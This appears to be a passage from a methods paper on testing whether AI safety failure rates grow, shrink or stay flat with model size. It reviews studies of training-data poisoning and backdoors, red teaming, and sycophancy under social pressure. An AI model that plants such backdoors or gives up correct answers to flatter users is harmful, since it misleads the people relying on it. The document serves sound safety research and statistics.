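### Why "no significant trend" is not "flat"

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are inconsistent with a slope of zero. Noisy data rarely are, so a poor study is more likely than a good one to find no significant trend. The slope for the three Qwen3.5 models in SSP-Bench wasn't significant, but its interval includes both a twelvefold fall and a nearly fourfold rise in the unsafe rate for each tenfold increase in model size.

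To support a flat trend, the researcher has to start from the opposite assumption, that the slope is too steep, and show that the data contradict it. The usual procedure is called two one-sided tests. The first test assumes that the true slope is −δ or lower, and the second assumes that it is δ or higher. With a fitted slope b and a standard error SE, the data reject both assumptions if

(b + δ)/SE > t and (δ − b)/SE > t,

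where t is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with m − 2 degrees of freedom. The true slope can't be too steep in both directions at once, so the chance of wrongly calling a steep trend flat is at most 5%. The two tests together are equivalent to checking whether the 90% interval, which leaves 5% on each side, fits inside the margin. More noise now makes the claim harder to support.

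Drug researchers face the same problem when they ask whether doubling a dose doubles a patient's exposure to the drug. Smith, Vandenhende and colleagues (2000), in *Confidence Interval Criteria for Assessment of Dose Proportionality*, fit a power law to exposure against dose. Here the slope of interest is 1, which means that exposure grows in proportion to dose. They allow the ratio of exposure to dose to change by a factor of 0.80 to 1.25 between the lowest and highest dose. Over a tenfold range of doses, this limits the slope to between 0.903 and 1.097.

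In one example from Smith and colleagues, volunteers took between 25 and 250 mg of an experimental anti-inflammatory drug. The slope for peak concentration had a 90% interval from 0.68 to 0.84, entirely below the lower limit of 0.903, so peak concentration was not proportional to dose. The interval for total exposure ran from 0.81 to just over 1.00. It included 1 but extended well below the lower limit, so they call the result inconclusive.

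Some trials still treat such a result as a success. *VTX-PID as a novel recombinant immunoglobulin G–degrading enzyme (IdeS)*, a report on a first human trial, accepts proportionality whenever the 95% interval includes 1. By that rule, the total exposure in the earlier example would count as proportional, and a trial with fewer patients would be more likely to pass.

### Setting the margin

It is easier to choose a margin as a total change than as a slope. Suppose a researcher decides that a failure rate is flat if it changes by a factor of at most 1.5 between 1B and 100B parameters. The margin is then

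δ = ln(1.5)/ln(100) = 0.088.

The next table shows how small the scatter has to be to support that claim. The third column gives the largest scatter that passes when the fitted slope is exactly zero. In practice, the fitted slope will differ from zero even when the true slope is zero, so the last column gives the largest scatter that leaves an 80% chance of passing in that case. Both columns assume model sizes evenly spaced on a log scale.

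| Sizes | t multiplier for a 90% interval | Largest scatter, fitted slope of zero | Largest scatter for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.31 | 0.045 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2.92 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 2.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

To support a claim about the trend with three sizes, the measurements would have to lie within about 3% of a straight line. With 1,000 prompts, prompt sampling alone adds more scatter than that to any failure rate below about 50%. With seven sizes, a scatter of 10% is acceptable, which is about the scatter in Wu and Wei's probe errors on their most regular task.

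A wider range of sizes doesn't relax these limits if the allowed change stays at a factor of 1.5 over the whole range. The slope estimate becomes more precise, but the margin for the slope shrinks by the same proportion, from 0.176 over one decade to 0.059 over three. A wider range does let the claim cover more sizes.

When an interval is too wide for the full range, it may still support a flat claim over a shorter one. Smith and colleagues calculate the widest range of doses over which proportionality holds, which was a factor of 3.3 for total exposure in their example. For model sizes, the equivalent formula is

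widest ratio of sizes = 1.5^(1/k),

where k is the distance from zero to the further end of the 90% interval. If the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.15, the trend is flat by this standard over any 15-fold range, though not over a 100-fold one. For the Gemma 3 data, the widest range is a factor of 2.3, less than the step from 1B to 4B.

The factor of 1.5 is a judgement about consequences and can't be derived from statistics alone. A rise from 2% to 3% may be tolerable for mildly rude answers but not for help with weapons. A researcher who chooses the factor after seeing the interval can always pick one large enough to call the trend flat.

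### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

One prominent claim that an effect stays flat as models grow concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in a model's training data to make it misbehave. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models at 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 documents planted to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers ran every combination of model size and document count with three seeds. They repeated all of pretraining for each seed, so the results include variation between pretraining runs, which most safety studies can't measure.

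They found that 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, because the amount of data grew in proportion to model size.

The number of documents an attacker needs lies between 100 and 250 at each of the four model sizes, so it changes by at most a factor of 2.5. A power law that stays within these limits must have a slope between −0.30 and 0.30. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would give a slope of 1 and require about 22 times as many documents for the 13B model as for the 600M model.

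The experiment therefore gives strong evidence against the fixed-percentage assumption, even with only four sizes, but weaker evidence that the number of documents needed is constant. If "flat" meant a change of at most a factor of 1.5 over this range, the margin would be ±0.13, and the limits of ±0.30 are wider than that. Testing more document counts between 100 and 250 would help more than adding sizes between 600M and 13B. For example, if 170 documents had also failed at every size, the number needed could have changed by at most a factor of 1.5.

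The flat result could also come from two opposite effects that cancel out. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, while the extra clean data may dilute the attack. Souly and colleagues discuss this possibility, and several of their other experiments vary the amount of data separately from model size. They trained the 600M and 2B models on half and twice the usual amount of data. They also fine-tuned an 8B model with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and found that the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their percentage of the data. Dilution therefore seems weak, at least in these settings. The result is more likely to hold when a developer changes the ratio of data to parameters than one based only on models with a single fixed ratio.

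The largest model had 13B parameters, and the planted behaviour was simple. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents and whether the effect survives later safety training.

### Susceptibility that grows with size

In an earlier study, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that larger models are more susceptible to poisoned data. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, between 1.5B and 72B parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. They then measured how much each model's score for the harmful behaviour had risen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

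Each series has only about three sizes, too few to support much of a claim on its own. Bowen and colleagues pooled all eight series in one regression that gives each series its own average and estimates a shared effect of size. Differences between developers therefore affect the estimate only if they change with size. The table gives the regression coefficients after five rounds of fine-tuning. The last column is a calculation that treats the eight series as the independent units and uses the t multiplier for seven degrees of freedom.

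| Behaviour in the poisoned data | Coefficient (standard error) | Reported p-value | 95% interval with eight units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | 0.016 to 0.110 |
| Political bias | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | 0.000 to 0.080 |
| Insecure code after a trigger | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | −0.014 to 0.062 |

The coefficient is the increase in score for each unit of log size. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger scores about 0.15 points higher on the first behaviour.

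By the four-way rule, susceptibility grows for harmful requests. For political bias, the result depends on whether models or series count as independent units, and the paper describes its standard errors as clustered by model in one place and by series in another. There are 24 models but only eight series, and the result is borderline if series are the units. The third trend is undetermined rather than flat, because its interval includes growth almost as fast as the estimate for harmful requests.

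In one series, Gemma 2, the larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour, against the overall trend. Bowen and colleagues singled it out after seeing the results, so they used a method that pulls extreme slopes toward the average. Even then, the estimated probability that susceptibility falls with size in Gemma 2 was 96% for harmful requests and over 99% for political bias. They suggest that distillation may explain this, or that the 2B model may be unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the growth in susceptibility with size is significant for all three behaviours after five rounds. Both fits are useful, but the one without Gemma 2 can't count as separate confirmation, because the researchers dropped a series they already knew ran against the trend.

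The study therefore supports the claim that the problem grows on average across the series it tested, but not that it grows in every family. The average growth is clear for only one of the three behaviours.

This is still much better evidence than the field had before. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) tested three sizes of one model series, between 770M and 11B parameters, and concluded that larger models are easier to poison. With the same 100 poisoned examples, the 3B model misclassified text more than twice as often as the smallest model. Bowen and colleagues point out that the study reported no error bars, and that in a second experiment the 11B model was less susceptible than the two smaller ones.

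The results of Bowen and colleagues and of Souly and colleagues can both be right because they measured different things. Bowen and colleagues kept the amount of fine-tuning data fixed and measured how much harm a model learned from it. Souly and colleagues let the pretraining data grow with model size and measured how many documents an attack needed. The results appear to conflict only when they are reduced to "poisoning gets worse with scale" and "poisoning doesn't depend on scale".

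### Red teaming at three sizes

Claims about direction often come from even fewer sizes. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) tested four types of model at 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters by having people try to get harmful answers from them. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. The trend was flat for the other three types: a plain model, a model with instructions to be helpful and harmless, and one that generated several answers and selected among them.

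"Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms" reports 38,961 attacks, enough for fairly precise comparisons between individual models. But each trend has only three points, so even a steady rise or fall could easily be chance. If the trend for models trained with human feedback had a scatter of 0.1, its slope would need to be about 0.6 or steeper, a fourfold change for each tenfold increase in size, for its 95% confidence interval to exclude zero.

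The flat results need even more caution. Even with a fitted slope of exactly zero, each of the three types would pass the equivalence test with a margin of 1.5 only if the scatter were below about 0.045. "No clear trend across three sizes" would be a safer description than "flat".

A claim that human feedback changes the effect of size also needs a confidence interval for the difference between two slopes. It isn't enough that one trend is clear and the others aren't. With equal scatter, the difference between two independent slopes has a standard error about 1.4 times that of either slope.

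*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested this kind of interaction on many more models. It measured how often 56 models from six families, ranging from 0.3B to 32B parameters, gave up a correct answer under social pressure. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, could make small models less robust but usually made large ones more robust. A study of assistants would therefore find a steeper improvement with size than a study of pretrained models from the same families.

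De Marez and colleagues also split each result into how strongly the model prefers the true answer without pressure and how far pressure shifts that preference. Larger pretrained models preferred the true answer more strongly but were also slightly more sensitive to pressure. So sycophancy can improve with size on one measure and worsen on another.

The study collected about 147,000 observations. It estimated how much of the variation comes from model size by resampling whole models rather than single observations, which avoids pseudoreplication.

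### When the comparison is a slope of 1

Some trends should be compared with a slope other than zero. Canale asks whether making a model safe takes a growing share of a developer's resources. He measures the training compute needed to bring a failure rate down to a fixed target, and compares its growth with a budget that grows in proportion to model size. A slope of 1 means that safety training takes a constant share of the budget, a lower slope means that the share falls, and a higher slope means that it rises.

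This suits Pythia because its models all trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute grows in proportion to size. If the amount of text also grew in proportion to size, pretraining compute would grow with the square of size, and the slope to compare against would be 2.

Canale set a margin of 0.1 around a slope of 1. He reports that safety takes relatively fewer resources if the slope's whole confidence interval lies below 0.9, relatively more if it lies above 1.1, and keeps pace if it lies between the two. He calls any other result undetermined. He preregistered two studies, publishing the analysis plan and this rule before he looked at the outcomes. Because each study tests several trends, he widens the intervals so that all of them together should contain the true slopes 95% of the time.

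The table applies his rule and then compares the same intervals with zero.

| Compute needed to correct | Sizes | Slope | Interval | Compared with 1 | Compared with 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on Pythia classifiers | 8 | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Relatively cheaper | Grows |
| False answers, Qwen2.5 | 7 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Relatively cheaper | Undetermined |
| Risky stated preferences, Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Relatively cheaper | Grows |
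| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined | Grows |
| Planted backdoor with a known trigger, Qwen2.5 | 5 | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined | Undetermined |

On Pythia, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much compute to defend, while its pretraining takes ten times as much. Defence compute therefore grows with model size but falls as a share of pretraining compute, from about 0.3% at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest. Someone who quoted only the slope of 0.60 could present it as bad news about total defence compute or good news about its share of pretraining.

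The Pythia verdict is less secure than one might expect from eight model sizes. The upper limit of 0.89 is just below 0.9, and it depends on treating all sixteen runs as independent. With one point per size, the wider interval that the rule requires would reach about 1.05, and the verdict would be undetermined.

Subsets of the data also fail to show whether the effect grows, shrinks or stays flat. The two seeds have slopes of 0.65 and 0.55 when fitted separately, but both intervals are too wide to tell. The four smallest sizes, the only ones that share a recipe, give a slope of 0.25 with an interval of −0.37 to 0.87, which is even wider under the rule. Across all eight sizes, the smallest model could train for up to 60 rounds and the largest for only 5. Canale notes that the extra rounds probably raised the cost for small models, which would make the slope too shallow.

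The result also depends on the type of training. When models were trained against a weaker attack, none of any size reached the target against the stronger one. That experiment therefore gives only a lower limit on the training each size needs to reach the target, which isn't enough to calculate a slope.

In the Qwen2.5 study, Canale used the same recipe for every size from 0.5B to 72B, with three seeds at each size except the largest. Canale reached a verdict on two of the four risks. Both verdicts held in a preregistered repeat on five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, but further checks weaken each verdict in at least one of the two model families.

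- **False answers.** The target was a false-answer rate of at most 10%. Before any correction, the rate fell from 53% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 12% in the largest, so the largest had very little left to correct. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own rate, the slope rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00, and the verdict became undetermined. In Qwen3, the original verdict survived this check.
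- **Risky stated preferences.** Halving the rate hardly changed the Qwen2.5 slope. In Qwen3, however, the verdict depended on the smallest model, which lost too much general ability during training to meet the target. Without it, the slope was 0.85, with an ordinary 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.20.

The sycophancy results don't show whether the effect grows, shrinks or stays flat, even with the two seeds that Canale later added at 72B, which narrow the interval only to 0.52 to 1.15. The test's 2,000 items are also not all independent, because they come from 55 questions. Allowing for this widens the registered interval to 0.30 to 1.49.

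A claim about how an effect changes with model size should name the quantity measured, because a behaviour can become more common without becoming harder to remove. In the sycophancy results, the rate of sycophantic answers before correction rose from 61% to 96% across the seven sizes, but correcting the 14B and 32B models took fewer training examples than correcting the smaller ones.

Both studies come from Canale's single-author preprint, and neither meets the full protocol it proposes. The protocol requires at least five model sizes spanning two orders of magnitude, all trained with the same data and recipe. The verdict must hold under two different measures of cost. It must also hold both with a fixed evaluator and with one that becomes stronger as the models grow, because a fixed evaluator may miss more of a larger model's failures. The Qwen2.5 study used one measure of cost, a fixed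 scoring rule and questions with two possible answers. It is mainly useful to other researchers for its method, since Canale fixed the margin in advance and accepted "undetermined" as a verdict.

### Minimum designs for each claim

The next table gives the minimum evidence needed to support each kind of claim about a safety measurement. Calculated entries follow from the formulas for a straight line with Gaussian scatter. Tested entries come from published forecasts of held-out models. Judged entries are recommendations that no study has tested directly.

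| Claim | Sizes | Range | Seeds | Held-out size | Fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows or shrinks | 5 (calculated) | 2 decades (calculated) | 1 per size, 3 at each end (judged) | None (judged) | Main metric, interval level, rule for dropping sizes (judged) |
| Flat | 7 (calculated) | 2 decades (judged) | 3 per size (calculated) | None (judged) | All of the above and the margin (judged) |
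| Forecast to the next size, 2–3 times larger | 5 (tested) | 1 decade (tested) | 1 per size, 3 at the largest (judged) | The largest (tested) | Curve, tolerance, "no change" baseline (judged) |
| Forecast a decade out | 7 (calculated) | 2 decades (calculated) | 3 per size (judged) | The three largest (calculated) | All of the above and the alternative curves (judged) |

Five model sizes spanning a hundredfold range give an 80% chance of detecting that a problem grows if it doubles with each tenfold increase in size and the scatter is at most about 0.25. For the same chance, the scatter can be at most 0.18 with four sizes and 0.06 with three. Repeats belong at the smallest and largest sizes because those affect the slope most.

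The entry for flatness assumes a margin of 1.5 times over the whole range and a scatter of at most 0.10. If single runs scatter by 0.17 entirely because of seed variation, averaging three seeds per size reduces the scatter to 0.10. If the scatter comes from lack of fit instead, the study would need more sizes or a wider margin.

The five sizes for a short forecast follow Choshen and colleagues' advice for pretraining loss, and the tenfold range follows Wu and Wei's results for probe error. A team forecasting refusals or successful jailbreaks should treat both entries as minimums. After the held-out test, the team can refit the curve to all five sizes to make the real forecast.

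For the longer forecast, seven sizes keep the prediction interval to a factor of 1.5 in each direction if the scatter is 0.1. Holding out the three largest of seven evenly spaced sizes leaves four that span a factor of ten. The largest held-out model is ten times larger than the largest of those four, which matches the distance of the real forecast. This holdout isn't a strict test on its own, because even with a scatter of 0.1 the prediction interval from the four sizes covers a factor of 2.7 in each direction.

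Qwen2.5 meets the requirements for the number and range of model sizes in all four rows, but not those for pretraining seeds. The four dense Qwen3.5 models and the four Gemma 3 models do not meet the requirement for number of sizes in any row. A recent family may therefore have too few sizes to support any of these claims, however many prompts a team runs.

### What to write when there are only three sizes

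With three sizes, a researcher can still make a well-supported claim about the models themselves. For the invented family with failure rates of 2.2% at 1B, 3.6% at 10B and 8.4% at 100B, a suitable wording would be:

> "The 100B model failed more often than the 1B model (8.4% against 2.2%). Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.27 to 0.86."

If the three rates are similar, the researcher can write "we found no clear trend across three sizes" and give the interval, but shouldn't call the trend flat. Whether or not the rates are similar, it is better not to forecast the rate for a larger model.

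Three sizes can be enough to detect a very steep trend. If a failure rate rises tenfold with each tenfold increase in model size, a study of three sizes spanning a hundredfold range has an 80% chance of detecting the trend, even with a scatter of 0.2. Three sizes can also be enough to reject a specific prediction that is far from the data. Similarly, four sizes were enough to reject the assumption that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training data.
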